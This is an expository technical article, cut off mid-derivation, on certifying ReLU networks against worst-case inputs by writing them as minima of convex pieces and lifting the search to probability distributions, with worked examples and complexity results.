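# Distributionally robust optimisation for computing worst-case inputs to neural networks

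## Worst-case inputs and worst-case distributions

A neural network is a function whose parameters are learned from data. It takes an input, such as the pixels of a photograph or the positions and speeds of two vehicles, and returns numbers that represent a class or a control signal. Networks that do well on ordinary inputs often fail when those inputs are changed by an amount too small for a human to notice. Researchers call the changed inputs adversarial examples. The worst-case input is the one on which the network does worst, out of all the inputs an adversary may choose. Finding it is an optimisation problem that is hard in general.

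Distributionally robust optimisation (DRO) studies decisions that must perform well under the least favourable probability distribution in some set. Its first results predate the first adversarial examples by more than half a century. DRO is relevant to neural networks because searching over single inputs has a counterpart in searching over probability distributions on those inputs. This second problem is more regular, and DRO already has tools for it.

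### The certification problem

A ReLU network alternates two kinds of operation. An affine function multiplies its input by a matrix and adds a constant vector. The activation function ReLU, short for rectified linear unit, then replaces each number z by max{0, z}. With affine functions A₁, …, A_L the whole network is the composition

A_L ∘ ReLU ∘ … ∘ ReLU ∘ A₁.

As long as no ReLU's input changes sign, each ReLU acts as either the identity or zero, so the network is affine. A ReLU network is therefore piecewise-linear, meaning that the input space divides into finitely many polyhedral regions and the function is affine on each. The function is continuous, but its slope jumps at the borders between regions.

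A classifier returns one score per class and predicts the class with the highest score. For an input whose true class is y, the margin function g is the score of y minus the highest score among the other classes. It is negative exactly when the network misclassifies the input. For a controller, g can be the output itself, with the sign chosen so that negative values are unsafe. Anderson, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2023), in *Tight Certified Robustness via Min-Max Representations of ReLU Neural Networks*, give the example of a vehicle's camera, where g is at least zero when the classifier reports a pedestrian. The adversary wants to push g below zero while a pedestrian is in view. It has no interest in making the classifier report a pedestrian who isn't there, so a single function whose negative values are unsafe is enough.

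The attack set X contains the inputs from which the adversary may choose. Usually it is a norm ball, the set of all x whose distance from a given input x̄ is at most ε. If distance means the largest change in any coordinate, the adversary may shift every pixel by up to ε independently, and the ball is a box. The certification problem is then

p* = inf { g(x) : x in X },

where inf, the infimum, is the greatest lower bound. When X is closed and bounded and g is continuous, some point of X attains it. If p* is below zero, that point is a successful attack, and the most damaging one available. If p* is at least zero, no input in X makes the network fail, and whoever has computed p* has proved the network robust on X.

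Much of the literature on attacks maximises a loss instead of minimising g. If the loss is −g, its maximum is −p* and occurs at the same input, so the two problems differ only in sign. The cross-entropy loss common in training also gives the same worst-case input when there are two classes, because it equals log(1 + e^(−g)), which falls as g rises.

### Why a failed attack proves nothing

For every point x in the attack set X, g(x) is an upper bound on p*. A certificate is a proven lower bound on g over all of X, and it is tight if it equals p*. A single point with a negative margin refutes robustness, and running the network once is enough to check it. Positive margins at finitely many points do not prove robustness, because X contains infinitely many others.

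The rules of the annual competition for neural network verifiers reflect this difference. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, describe a scheme that gives 10 points for a correct answer of either kind and deducts 150 for a wrong one. When two tools disagree, the tool that claims a violation must produce the offending input, and the organisers then evaluate the network on that input themselves. In 2026 they stopped allowing numerical tolerance on the input constraints, because a slightly enlarged attack set can contain a violation that the true set does not.

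Most attacks are local searches. The standard one, projected gradient descent (PGD), starts at a point of X, computes the direction in which the margin falls fastest, takes a step that way, moves the result back into X if it has left, and repeats. Such a search finds the bottom of whatever valley it starts in. Take

g(x) = min{ |x + 2| + 1, 2|x − 3| − 1 }

on the interval from −4 to 4. The graph has two valleys, one with its bottom at x = −2, where g is 1, and one with its bottom at x = 3, where g is −1. A search from 0 goes left, because g falls in that direction, and stops at −2 with a positive margin. It has found no attack, although every input strictly between 2.5 and 3.5 is one.

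Restarting from random points solves this small example, since any start to the right of 2/3 leads to the deeper valley, but it may not work in many dimensions. For example, if the good starting points cover half the range in each of 25 coordinates, they fill one part in 2²⁵ of the attack set, or about one in 34 million.

Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, deliberately built networks with such hidden valleys. They planted ten counterexamples, inputs that the network misclassifies, in each of 26 small networks while training the networks to resist attacks everywhere else. They then ran PGD with 1,000 restarts and 5,000 steps, along with AutoAttack, which combines several attack methods. These attacks missed 206 of the 260 planted counterexamples. In the two networks where the team measured the distance, a counterexample lay on average less than 0.001 from an input that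 the network classifies correctly, while the attack sets had radii of 0.5 and 0.2. Because these networks were built to hide counterexamples, the count doesn't indicate how often PGD fails after ordinary training, but it does show that a counterexample can exist even when a strong attack fails to find one.

*Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) made an older comparison on a more ordinary network, with fewer than 100 hidden neurons. It used an exact verifier to find the closest misclassified image to each of ten handwritten digits, and compared the distances with those found by a strong iterative attack. On average the attack came within about 12 per cent of the optimum, but in many individual cases the optimum was 30 or 40 per cent closer. Taking random steps before the descent did not help much, and in the worst cases the gradient initially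 led away from the optimum. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) likewise found an adversarial example wherever PGD found one, as well as valid ones that PGD had missed. Local search is therefore an effective attack, but its failure to find an adversarial example is weak evidence that a network is safe.

Deciding whether a ReLU network has a counterexample is NP-complete, so no known exact method runs in time polynomial in the size of the network. In the experiments of *Global Optimization of Objective Functions Represented by ReLU Networks* (2020), gradient-based solvers typically finished within a second, while the running time of exact solvers grew exponentially with network size. The usual alternative is a relaxation, which replaces the set of outputs that the network can produce with a larger convex set and minimises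 over that. The result is a valid certificate, but often a loose one. In *A Convex Relaxation Barrier to Tight Robustness Verification of Neural Networks*, Salman, Yang and colleagues (2019) used more than 22 CPU-years to solve the best relaxation in a broad class to optimality, and the gap between the certificates and the results of PGD hardly narrowed.

The gap between the best attack and the best certificate can cover a good share of the data. *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models* (2018) reports figures for a digit classifier trained to be easy to verify. With pixel changes of up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1, PGD raised the error rate to 10.34 per cent, while the proven upper bound was 14.88 per cent. The 4.5 per cent of digits in between are ones on which PGD missed an attack, ones on which the solver ran out of time, or a mixture.

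A bug in the program that computes a certificate can also make the certificate wrong. Zhou and colleagues planted counterexamples to properties that three well-established verifiers nevertheless reported as proved. Two of these verifiers used the same library, which silently returned wrong bounds for average-pooling layers whose stride differed from the window width. In 2026, Ladner and colleagues wrote that neural network verification "remains an open problem".

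### Convex programs and duality

The two-valley function causes trouble because it is not convex. A set is convex if it contains the whole segment between any two of its points, and a function is convex if its graph never rises above the chord between any two points on the graph. A convex program minimises a convex function over a convex set, and every local minimum of such a program is a global one. A linear program is a convex program with an affine objective and a set defined by affine inequalities. George Dantzig's simplex algorithm of 1947 solves linear programs. Polynomial-time methods for linear programs followed in 1979 and 1984, and for broad classes of convex programs in the 1990s, according to the survey *Distributionally Robust Optimization* (Kuhn, Shafiee and Wiesemann, 2024).

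Convex programs also come with certificates. Consider only the deeper valley, 2|x − 3| − 1, which is the larger of the two affine functions 2x − 7 and 5 − 2x. To find its lowest point for x between −4 and 4, minimise t subject to

t ≥ 2x − 7,
t ≥ 5 − 2x.

Now pick a weight w between 0 and 1, multiply the first line by w and the second by 1 − w, and add them. Every feasible t must satisfy

t ≥ (4w − 2)x + 5 − 12w.

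With w = 0 the right-hand side is 5 − 2x, which is never below −3 on the interval, so the minimum is at least −3. With w = 1/4 the bound improves to −2. With w = 1/2 the variable x drops out and the bound is −1. The dual problem is to find the weight that gives the highest bound. No weight gives a bound above the true minimum, which follows from the addition alone and is called weak duality. Strong duality means that the best bound equals the minimum. Here x = 3 attains −1, so the bound from w = 1/2 is tight, which shows that x = 3 and w = 1/2 are both optimal.

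Strong duality holds for every linear program with a finite optimal value. A general convex program needs an extra condition, most often the existence of a Slater point, which is a feasible point at which every nonlinear inequality holds strictly. Whether a Slater point exists depends on how the feasible set is written as well as on the set itself. Zhen, Kuhn and Wiesemann (2021) point out in *Mathematical Foundations of Robust and Distributionally Robust Optimization* that the set containing only zero has a Slater point when written as x = 0 but none when written as x² ≤ 0. Without convexity, the primal and dual optima can differ, and the dual then gives a certificate that is valid but not tight.

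The margin functions of neural networks are not convex, but the results above are still useful for two reasons. First, every ReLU network equals a minimum of finitely many convex functions of the kind just minimised, as the two-valley example does. Second, letting the adversary choose a probability distribution makes the objective linear, whatever the shape of g.

### From single points to distributions

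A discrete distribution μ places probabilities λ₁, …, λ_m, which are nonnegative and sum to one, on points x₁, …, x_m. A point that carries positive probability is an atom. The expectation of g under μ is the weighted average

E_μ[g] = λ₁g(x₁) + … + λ_m g(x_m),

with an integral in place of the sum for continuous distributions. The simplest distribution is the point mass, or Dirac measure, δ_x, which puts all its probability on x. Its expectation is g(x) itself, so single inputs are a special case of distributions. For the two-valley function, the point mass at 3 has expectation −1, and the distribution with half its probability at −2 and half at 3 has expectation 0.

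The expectation of g is a linear function of the distribution, however irregular g is, because mixing two distributions mixes their expectations in the same proportions. But a distribution on X has infinitely many degrees of freedom. Much of DRO consists of reducing such infinite-dimensional problems to finite-dimensional ones.

DRO lies between two older ways of deciding under uncertainty. A stochastic program assumes a known distribution for the uncertain quantity Z and minimises the expected loss. A robust program knows only a set of possible values and minimises the loss at the worst of them. A distributionally robust program takes a set of distributions, the ambiguity set 𝒫, and chooses the decision d that minimises

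sup { E_P[ℓ(d, Z)] : P in 𝒫 },

the expected loss under the worst distribution in the set. Zhen and colleagues describe the common picture of a game between a decision maker and an adversary, "nature", who controls the uncertainty. For a trained network the decision is already fixed and only nature's move is left. Kuhn and colleagues call that inner problem nature's subproblem and regard it as the feature that sets DRO apart from its neighbours.

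Researchers usually trace the field to Herbert Scarf's 1958 paper on the newsvendor, who must order q newspapers before knowing the demand D. Unsold copies and missed sales both cost money. Scarf supposed that the newsvendor knows only the mean and variance of demand. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) summarises his procedure as using duality to find the distribution that maximises the cost of a given order, then choosing the order that minimises this maximum cost.

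A short calculation shows what the first step yields. The shortage max{0, D − q} equals half the sum of |D − q| and D − q. The expectation of |D − q| is at most the square root of the expectation of (D − q)², which the mean m and the standard deviation s determine. The expected shortage is therefore at most

½ ( √(s² + (q − m)²) − (q − m) ).

With m = 100, s = 30 and an order of 140, the bound is 5 copies. Demand of 90 with probability 0.9 and 190 with probability 0.1 has this mean and standard deviation, and its expected shortage equals the bound. This two-atom distribution is therefore the worst of the infinitely many in the family. Worst cases with only a few atoms make DRO useful for finding inputs, because each atom is a concrete point that one can read off.

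For decades each such result needed its own proof. Zhen and colleagues describe "intricate ad hoc arguments" in Scarf's paper and in Jitka Žáčková's 1966 work on linear programs, both of which covered only special ambiguity sets. From the early 2000s, researchers made duality the general method, mostly for ambiguity sets that fix or bound some moments, such as means and variances. Very different distributions can share the same moments, so these sets always contain implausible distributions, however much data is available. In the 2010s researchers turned to sets of all distributions within some radius of a reference distribution, usually that of the data. The radius can shrink as data accumulate. One measure of closeness is a transport distance, which measures how much probability must be moved, and how far, to turn the reference distribution into the adversary's.

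The first problem is to find the worst single input to a trained network in the attack set X. The adversary may use any distribution on X, including a point mass, and the goal is to compute p* exactly and find the input that attains it. The second problem is to find the worst distribution of inputs when the adversary starts from a whole data set and has a transport budget, which limits the average movement. Kuhn, Mohajerin Esfahani and colleagues (2019) set up the general form of this second problem in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, using a ball of distributions around the one that gives each of N data points probability 1/N.

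For the two-valley function, the questions have different answers. Let the data be the points 0 and 1, each with margin 3. An adversary who may move each point by at most 1 can reduce the margins to 2 and 1, which causes no error. An adversary who may move the points by 1 on average can leave the first point in place and move the second from 1 to 3, where its margin is −1, causing an error.

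## Writing a ReLU network as a minimum of convex functions

The two-valley function min{ |x + 2| + 1, 2|x − 3| − 1 } is not convex, but each of its valleys is, and a linear program finds the bottom of either one. The min-max form has the same structure for any number of inputs and valleys. A function g of d inputs is in min-max form if

g(x) = min_i max_j ( a_ij · x + b_ij ),

where i runs from 1 to m and j from 1 to n. Each a_ij is a vector of d slopes and each b_ij is a number. For a fixed i, the inner maximum

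g_i(x) = max_j ( a_ij · x + b_ij )

is a piece, and g(x) is the smallest of the m pieces at x.

Each piece g_i is convex because it is a maximum of affine functions. Between two points u and v, each affine function equals its own chord, which lies on or below the chord of g_i because g_i is at least as large as the affine function at both ends. Their maximum, g_i, therefore also lies on or below its chord. The outer minimum can make g non-convex. If one piece is low at u and another is low at v, then g is low at both points, but every piece, and therefore g, may be high halfway between them.

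Anderson and colleagues assume that all pieces have the same number n of affine functions. This loses no generality, because repeating one of the functions in a shorter piece brings the number up to n without changing the piece's value.

DRO theorems usually concern a loss that nature maximises. With −g as the loss,

−g(x) = max_i min_j ( −a_ij · x − b_ij ),

and a minimum of affine functions is concave. The loss is therefore a pointwise maximum of finitely many concave functions, which is the standard assumption under which DRO problems reduce to finite convex programs. The order of the two operations matters. A piecewise-linear g also equals a maximum of minima, but the inner functions are then concave, and minimising a maximum of concave functions is not in general a convex program, nor does it split into several.

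### A running example

Let g(x) = min{ g₁(x), g₂(x) }, with

g₁(x) = |x + 1| + 0.5 = max{ x + 1.5, −x − 0.5 },
g₂(x) = 2|x − 1| − 0.25 = max{ 2x − 2.25, 1.75 − 2x }.

There are two pieces and four affine functions. To obtain g from a ReLU network, note that min{a, b} = a − max{0, a − b}, so

g = g₁ − ReLU(g₁ − g₂).

The absolute values also have to be written with ReLUs, using |z| = ReLU(z) + ReLU(−z). The first hidden layer has four neurons, which compute ReLU(x + 1), ReLU(−x − 1), ReLU(x − 1) and ReLU(1 − x). A second hidden layer computes ReLU(g₁) and ReLU(g₁ − g₂), and the output is the first minus the second. Since g₁ is always at least 0.5, ReLU(g₁) = g₁. The network has six hidden neurons, and its two valleys are not apparent from its weights.

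The attack set is the ball with centre −0.25 and radius 1.25, or the interval from −1.5 to 1. Near the centre, g(x) = x + 1.5, so g(−0.25) = 1.25 and g decreases to the left. Descent from the centre stops at x = −1, where the margin is 0.5. The worst-case input is x = 1, the right end of the interval, where g(1) = −0.25. Only inputs above 0.875 are successful attacks, and they make up 5 per cent of the attack set.

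Over the whole line, g divides into five regions:

| Inputs | g(x) equals |
|---|---|
| x ≤ −1 | −x − 0.5 |
| −1 ≤ x ≤ 1/12 | x + 1.5 |
| 1/12 ≤ x ≤ 1 | 1.75 − 2x |
| 1 ≤ x ≤ 3.75 | 2x − 2.25 |
| x ≥ 3.75 | x + 1.5 |

The function x + 1.5 appears twice, so there are more regions than affine functions. In higher dimensions this difference can become enormous.

### Why every ReLU network has the form

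Suppose one knows only a table like this, and not the pieces. Ovchinnikov proved in *Max-Min Representation of Piecewise Linear Functions* that one can always rebuild the function by taking minima and maxima of the affine functions in the table, without adding new ones. Such an expression is called a lattice polynomial. Ovchinnikov's version is a maximum of minima, and applying it to −g and changing the sign gives the min-max form.

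*Decomposition Polyhedra of Piecewise Linear Functions* (Brandenburg, Grillo and Hertrich, 2024) gives an explicit construction, credited to Kripfganz and Schulze (1987). For each region P_i, on which g equals the affine function f_i, one piece is the maximum of all the affine functions of g that are at most f_i throughout P_i. The function g is the minimum of these pieces.

On P_i, the piece equals g because the collection contains f_i and otherwise only functions below it there. The piece must also never drop below g elsewhere, or the minimum would be too low. Let p be a point inside P_i and q any other point, and consider g along the straight line from p to q. Subtracting the same affine function from g and from each of its affine functions doesn't change how they compare, so we can assume that g is zero at both p and q. If g starts out level or upwards, the affine function it follows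 at p is at least zero at q. If g starts out downwards, it must climb back to zero, and the affine function it follows when it first gets there is negative at p and at least zero at q. In both cases, some affine function of g is at most g(p) at p and at least g(q) at q. If the regions are fine enough that no two of the affine functions cross inside one, that function is at most g on all of P_i. It therefore belongs to the collection, so the piece is at least g(q) at q. Ovchinnikov's own proof uses induction on the number of hyperplanes that separate the two regions.

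The straight walk has to stay inside the domain, so the domain must be convex. *Discrete piecewise linear functions* (Ovchinnikov, 2008) gives a counterexample on a nonconvex domain. The domain is the set of points (x, y) with y ≤ |x|, which has two upward arms. The function equals y where both coordinates are nonnegative and 0 elsewhere. Its two affine pieces, 0 and y, take the same values at (1, 0.5) as at (−1, 0.5), so any formula made of their minima and maxima gives the same answer at both points. But the function is 0.5 at the first point and 0 at the second. This problem doesn't arise for neural networks because they are defined on the whole space, which is convex.

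The theorem was stated before it was proved. According to Ovchinnikov, R. H. Wilkinson first stated it in 1963, in a paper on generating functions with analog diode circuits, and Tarela and Martínez repeated it in 1999 with an argument that never used convexity. Chen, Garudadri and Rao (2022), in *Improved Bounds on Neural Complexity for Representing Piecewise Linear Functions*, give Tarela and Martínez more credit. They trace Tarela and Martínez's version to a 1990 paper by Tarela and co-workers, regard it as equivalent to Ovchinnikov's, and note that the 1999 statement emphasises the convexity of the regions.

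A ReLU network is piecewise-linear on the whole space, so the lattice theorem applies. This is the entire proof Anderson and colleagues give for their first theorem. Conversely, Arora and co-authors showed in 2018 that every continuous piecewise-linear function is exactly the output of some ReLU network (cited in *Shallower ReLU Network Representations via Exact Linear Algebra*, 2026). ReLU networks, piecewise-linear functions and min-max forms therefore describe the same class of functions. Anderson and colleagues add that min-max forms can approximate any continuous function on a closed and bounded set arbitrarily closely, because ReLU networks can.

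The theorem guarantees that a form exists and puts no limit on its size. Even the running example shows some waste. From the table, the recipe produces one piece per region:

- max{ −x − 0.5, x + 1.5, 2x − 2.25 }, from each of the first two regions;
- g₂, from each of the next two;
- max{ x + 1.5, 1.75 − 2x }, from the last.

Three of the five functions are distinct, although two would be enough. On the attack set, x is at most 1, so only the first three regions matter, and the recipe returns only g₁ and 1.75 − 2x, which equals g₂ on that interval.

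### How many pieces a network needs

Let k be the number of different affine functions that g uses and q the smallest number of convex regions on which it is affine. Chen and colleagues prove that

k ≤ q ≤ min{ C(K, 0) + C(K, 1) + … + C(K, d), k! }, with K = k(k − 1)/2,

where C(K, r) is the number of ways to choose r objects from K. Two affine functions agree on at most a hyperplane, which gives at most K hyperplanes for all pairs, and the sum is the largest number of regions into which K hyperplanes can cut d-dimensional space. Within one region the k functions have a fixed order, and there are k! orders. In the running example k is 4 and K is 6, so q can be at most 7, and it is 5.

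The recipe yields at most q pieces with at most k affine functions each. For every region and every affine function, solving a linear program shows whether the function stays on the required side of g. Given a list of the regions, the whole procedure therefore takes polynomial time in the length of the list. Chen and colleagues use this to convert piecewise-linear functions into networks, by comparing functions in pairs as in a knockout tournament. The number of hidden neurons grows at most in proportion to kq. A function made up of five different affine functions needs at most 3,615 hidden neurons, however many inputs it has.

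Translating a min-max form into a ReLU network is therefore easy. The reverse takes a lot of computation because a small network can have a very large number of regions. In a network with d inputs and one hidden layer, each neuron switches on or off at a hyperplane, so N neurons can create up to C(N, 0) + … + C(N, d) regions. Chen and colleagues credit this count to Pascanu and co-workers (2014), who also showed that the largest possible number of regions grows at least exponentially with the number of hidden layers. A single layer of 100 neurons gives at most 5,051 regions with two inputs, but up to 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰, with the 784 pixels of a small digit image. A trained network may have far fewer regions than these maxima.

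Many regions need not mean many pieces, since a convex function with a million regions is a single piece. But some small networks do need an enormous number of pieces. Consider

h(x) = min{ x₁, 1 − x₁ } + … + min{ x_d, 1 − x_d }

on the cube where every coordinate lies between 0 and 1. Since min{z, 1 − z} = z − ReLU(2z − 1), one hidden layer with d + 1 neurons computes h. Each coordinate needs one neuron for ReLU(2x_i − 1), and one more carries the sum x₁ + … + x_d, which is never negative on the cube and so passes through its ReLU unchanged. The function is zero at each of the 2^d corners and positive at the midpoint between any two of them. Suppose a convex piece were zero at two corners. By convexity it would be at most zero at their midpoint, where h is positive, but no piece can be smaller than the minimum of all the pieces. Each corner therefore needs a piece of its own. With 30 inputs,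 a network of 31 neurons needs more than a billion pieces.

Depth has the same effect with only one input. The function t(x) = 2 ReLU(x) − 4 ReLU(x − ½) forms one tooth, rising from 0 to 1 and falling back to 0 as x goes from 0 to 1. Feeding its output into another copy of t gives two teeth, a third copy gives four, and L copies give 2^(L−1). The 2^(L−1) + 1 zeros between and beside the teeth each need their own piece, for the same reason as the corners of the cube. A network with twenty layers of two neurons therefore requires at least 524,289 pieces.

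This growth comes from the arithmetic at each layer. *Lattice theory and algebraic models for deep convolutional learning* (2026) traces the lattice form of a deep ReLU network through its activations and compositions. When a layer adds two functions with m₁ and m₂ pieces, the sum can have m₁m₂ pieces, because any piece of one can combine with any piece of the other. The function h is a sum of d terms with two pieces each, so it has exactly 2^d pieces.

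This growth can occur even with few affine functions. The median of 21 numbers uses only 21, the coordinates themselves. It is the minimum, over all choices of eleven of the numbers, of the largest number chosen, which is a case of Ovchinnikov's formula for order statistics. There are 352,716 such choices, and the midpoint argument shows that each needs its own piece. Even when the affine functions are known, the way to combine them must still be found. *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020) counts 2^M possible inner groups for M affine functions and 2^(2^M) possible sets of groups, which gives 65,536 sets for the four functions of the running example. A more careful enumeration avoids the double exponential.

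A difference of two convex functions can be a much shorter description. To get one from any min-max form, let G be the sum of all pieces and H the maximum of the functions G − g_i, so that g = G − H. In the running example, G is g₁ + g₂ and H is max{ g₁, g₂ }. A network with one hidden layer can be split directly, because the neurons with positive output weights form one convex function and those with negative weights form the other. Brandenburg and colleagues prove that this split has the fewest regions possible, once neurons that switch at the same hyperplane have been merged. For h, the split is the sum of the x_i minus the sum of the ReLU(2x_i − 1), which takes d + 1 neurons instead of 2^d pieces. The shorter form does not help with certification, because subtracting a convex function makes the objective nonconvex again and leaves no separate convex pieces to minimise. *Representing Piecewise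 Linear Functions by Functions with Small Arity* (2023) discusses a third standard form, a weighted sum of maxima, each over at most d + 1 affine functions. It has the same problem, because some of the weights may be negative.

Beyond such special cases, finding the smallest difference of convex functions is an open problem, and Brandenburg and colleagues write that no finite procedure is known for the general case. They show that a construction by Tran and Wang (2024), which is optimal for two inputs, does not extend to higher dimensions in the way its inventors had suggested. If one fixes in advance where the two functions may have kinks, the possible splits form a polyhedron. Searching its corners finds a smallest split, though there may be very many corners. For order statistics such as the median, the split derived from the min-max recipe is not among the smallest.

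### Why no fast conversion can exist

The cube and the sawtooth need huge min-max forms, but their minimum is plainly zero, so neither shows that certification is hard. Certification is hard because it can encode logic problems. *Polynomial-Time Reachability for LTI Systems with Two-Level Lattice Neural Network Controllers* (2022) reports that the proof that verification is NP-complete encodes one called 3-SAT. The same paper lists computing the smallest successful perturbation as NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP, which most computer scientists believe is impossible.

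An instance of 3-SAT is a list of clauses, such as "A or B or not C", each with three different variables. The question is whether some choice of true and false satisfies them all. The function h makes a short encoding possible. Let x_i stand for the i-th variable, with 1 for true and 0 for false. For each clause c, let s_c(x) be the sum of its three terms, where a variable contributes x_i and a negated variable contributes 1 − x_i. Define

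g(x) = h(x) + Σ_c ReLU( 1 − s_c(x) ) − ½.

This network has one hidden layer, with one neuron for each variable, one for each clause and one for the sum of the x_i. The attack set is the unit cube, which is an ℓ∞ ball of radius ½.

If some choice satisfies every clause, the corresponding corner makes h and all the clause terms zero, so the margin there is −½. If no choice does, rounding any x in the cube to the nearest corner moves its coordinates by h(x) in total. Some clause c fails at that corner, so s_c is zero there and s_c(x) is at most h(x). The clause's neuron then contributes at least 1 − h(x), which makes g(x) at least ½. Finding the sign of the worst-case margin therefore solves the 3-SAT problem, even for a network with a single hidden layer.

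Suppose an algorithm could convert any ReLU network into min-max form in polynomial time. Its output would contain only polynomially many pieces. A linear program can minimise each piece over a box, as it did for the deeper of the two valleys, and the smallest of the m results is p*. One could therefore verify every ReLU network and solve 3-SAT in polynomial time.

The cube example rules out such a conversion even without assuming that P differs from NP, since no algorithm can write down 2^d pieces in polynomial time. The hardness argument also applies to shortcuts such as converting the network only on the attack set, dropping pieces that never attain the minimum, or preserving only the sign of p*. Unless P equals NP, none of these can run in polynomial time on all networks and produce a form that a polynomial-time method can minimise. *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*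 (Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma, 2026) describes complete verifiers, the tools that compute exact bounds, as taking exponential time in the worst case.

*Bounding the Complexity of Formally Verifying Neural Networks* (2020) proves that the time needed to verify a shallow network grows only polynomially with the number of neurons, if everything else about the problem is held fixed. The 3-SAT network is also shallow, but its number of inputs grows with the number of variables, so the results do not conflict. The same paper proves a polynomial bound for two-level lattice networks, whose architecture is a lattice polynomial, and notes that the bound does not account for how much a network of a given size can express. Anderson and colleagues also claim exact certificates in polynomial time. This is correct when the input is a min-max form and the polynomial is in the size of that form,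 but the guarantee does not cover an ordinary ReLU network, which would first have to be converted.

### Training the min-max form directly

An engineer who has not yet trained a network can avoid the conversion by choosing m and n and learning the slopes a_ij and constants b_ij from data. Anderson and colleagues do this in their experiments. The certificate then applies to the model in use, and the engineer knows before training starts how much computation the certificate will take.

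*AReN* (2019) builds the lattice form into a ReLU architecture for controllers. The first stage computes N affine functions, the second routes them to networks that each take a minimum over N inputs, and the third takes the maximum of the results. Each minimum has N inputs because the designer does not know in advance how many functions it needs, and duplicates fill the unused inputs.

A min-max model for a data set can be far smaller than one converted from a network. Anderson and colleagues cite a result that p points can be separated from q others with at most pq affine functions. For each point u_i of the first group and v_j of the second, the construction places an affine function that is negative at u_i and positive at v_j in position (i, j) of the min-max form. At u_i, every function in piece i is negative, so g is negative. At v_j, every piece contains a positive function, so g is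 positive. Fitting the training data this way does not guarantee that a model of that size will classify new inputs well.

The remaining option is to train a min-max model g̃ to imitate an existing network g. If the two differ by at most δ on the attack set, then the minimum of g̃ minus δ is a valid lower bound on g there. Proving that δ is correct requires bounding g − g̃ over the whole attack set, not just at sampled inputs. Because g − g̃ is also the output of a ReLU network, finding this bound is another verification problem of the kind that the imitation was supposed to avoid.

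## From a search over inputs to a convex program over distributions

Once a network is in min-max form, Anderson and colleagues take two steps to compute p*, the smallest value of g on the attack set X, and find an input that attains it. They first replace the search over points of X with a search over probability distributions on X, which makes the objective linear and the number of variables infinite. They then apply a DRO theorem that reduces this infinite problem to a finite convex program with at most one atom for each piece.

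The attack set must be convex. We also assume that it is nonempty and defined by the inequalities c₁(x) ≤ 0, …, c_K(x) ≤ 0, where each c_k is a continuous convex function. A norm ball of radius ε around x̄ needs only one inequality, with c(x) = ‖x − x̄‖ − ε.

### The lift

The lifted problem is

p' = inf { E_μ[g] : μ is a probability distribution on X }.

The optimal value p' of the program over distributions equals p*, the minimum of g over X. For every x in X, the point mass δ_x is an allowed distribution under which g has expectation g(x), so p' is at most p*. Conversely, g is at least p* everywhere on X, so its expectation under any allowed distribution is at least p*, and so is p'. The equality holds for any function g with a finite minimum, whether or not it has a min-max form.

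An optimal distribution also reveals where the minimum lies. Suppose μ puts probabilities λ₁, …, λ_m on points u₁, …, u_m of X and attains p'. Because the probabilities sum to one,

λ₁( g(u₁) − p* ) + … + λ_m( g(u_m) − p* ) = 0.

None of the terms is negative, so all of them are zero, and g(u_i) = p* wherever λ_i is positive. Every atom of an optimal discrete distribution is therefore a worst-case input.

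The mean of an optimal distribution may not be a worst-case input. The running example is g = min{ g₁, g₂ }, with g₁(x) = |x + 1| + 0.5 and g₂(x) = 2|x − 1| − 0.25 on the interval from −1.5 to 1. If we raise g₂ until its minimum is also 0.5, the inputs −1 and 1 are equally bad, and the distribution with half its probability on each is optimal. Its mean is 0, where the margin is 1.5 rather than 0.5. To find an attack, one has to read off the atoms one at a time.

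The lift removes local minima. In the original example, the margin is 0.5 at −1 and −0.25 at 1. An attacker who moves a single point from −1 to 1 must pass through x = 1/12, where the margin peaks at about 1.58. If the attacker instead moves probability, with a share s at 1 and the rest at −1, the expected margin is 0.5 − 0.75s, which falls at a constant rate as s grows from 0 to 1.

The lifted problem is linear, but it has far more dimensions than the original search. If the adversary could use only finitely many points, a distribution would be a list of weights, one per point, and the lifted problem would be a linear program. But a digit image with 784 pixels has 2⁷⁸⁴ versions, about 10²³⁶, even if each pixel may take only its lowest or highest allowed value. Writing down the program's objective would require evaluating g at every point, and one could then pick the smallest value directly.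 The full attack set contains infinitely many points.

The dual of the lifted problem has the opposite shape:

maximise α subject to α ≤ g(x) for every x in X.

The dual problem has a single variable and infinitely many constraints. Its feasible values are exactly the valid certificates, and its optimal value is again p*. So far, both problems only restate the original one and are no easier to solve, so progress depends on the structure of g.

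### One atom per piece

Let μ be any distribution on X. For i = 1, …, m, let part i be the set of points in X where the i-th piece is smallest, with ties going to the piece that comes first. Let λ_i be the probability of part i, and let u_i be the mean of μ within that part. Because X is convex and closed, u_i lies in X.

Within part i, g equals the convex function g_i. Jensen's inequality states that a convex function at the mean of a distribution is at most the mean of the function. So g_i(u_i) is at most the average of g over part i, and adding up the parts gives

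λ₁g₁(u₁) + … + λ_m g_m(u_m) ≤ E_μ[g].

Since g(u_i) is at most g_i(u_i), the distribution with probability λ_i at u_i is at least as damaging as μ. The adversary therefore needs at most one atom per piece. Zhen and colleagues apply this merging argument to discrete distributions to show that two of their finite problems are equivalent.

In the running example, suppose the distribution puts probability ¼ on each of −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1. The margins there are 1, 1, 0.75 and −0.25, with an average of 0.625. Merging the first two points, which belong to g₁, puts probability ½ on −1, where g₁ is 0.5. Merging the last two, which belong to g₂, puts probability ½ on 0.75, where g₂ is 0.25. The average falls to 0.375. Merging points from different pieces can raise the average instead. For example, the points −1 and 1 have an average margin of 0.125, but the margin at their midpoint is 1.5.

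The adversary's problem is now finite:

minimise λ₁g₁(u₁) + … + λ_m g_m(u_m)

over probabilities λ_i and points u_i of X. It has m(d + 1) variables when the inputs have d coordinates. It is not convex, however, because it multiplies variables with each other. Even for g_i(u) = u, the term λ_i u_i is 0 at (λ_i, u_i) = (1, 0) and at (0, 1), but ¼ halfway between them, which puts the graph above its chord.

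A change of variables removes the product. Let x_i = λ_i u_i be the scaled point. For an affine function a · u + b,

λ_i( a · u_i + b ) = a · x_i + bλ_i,

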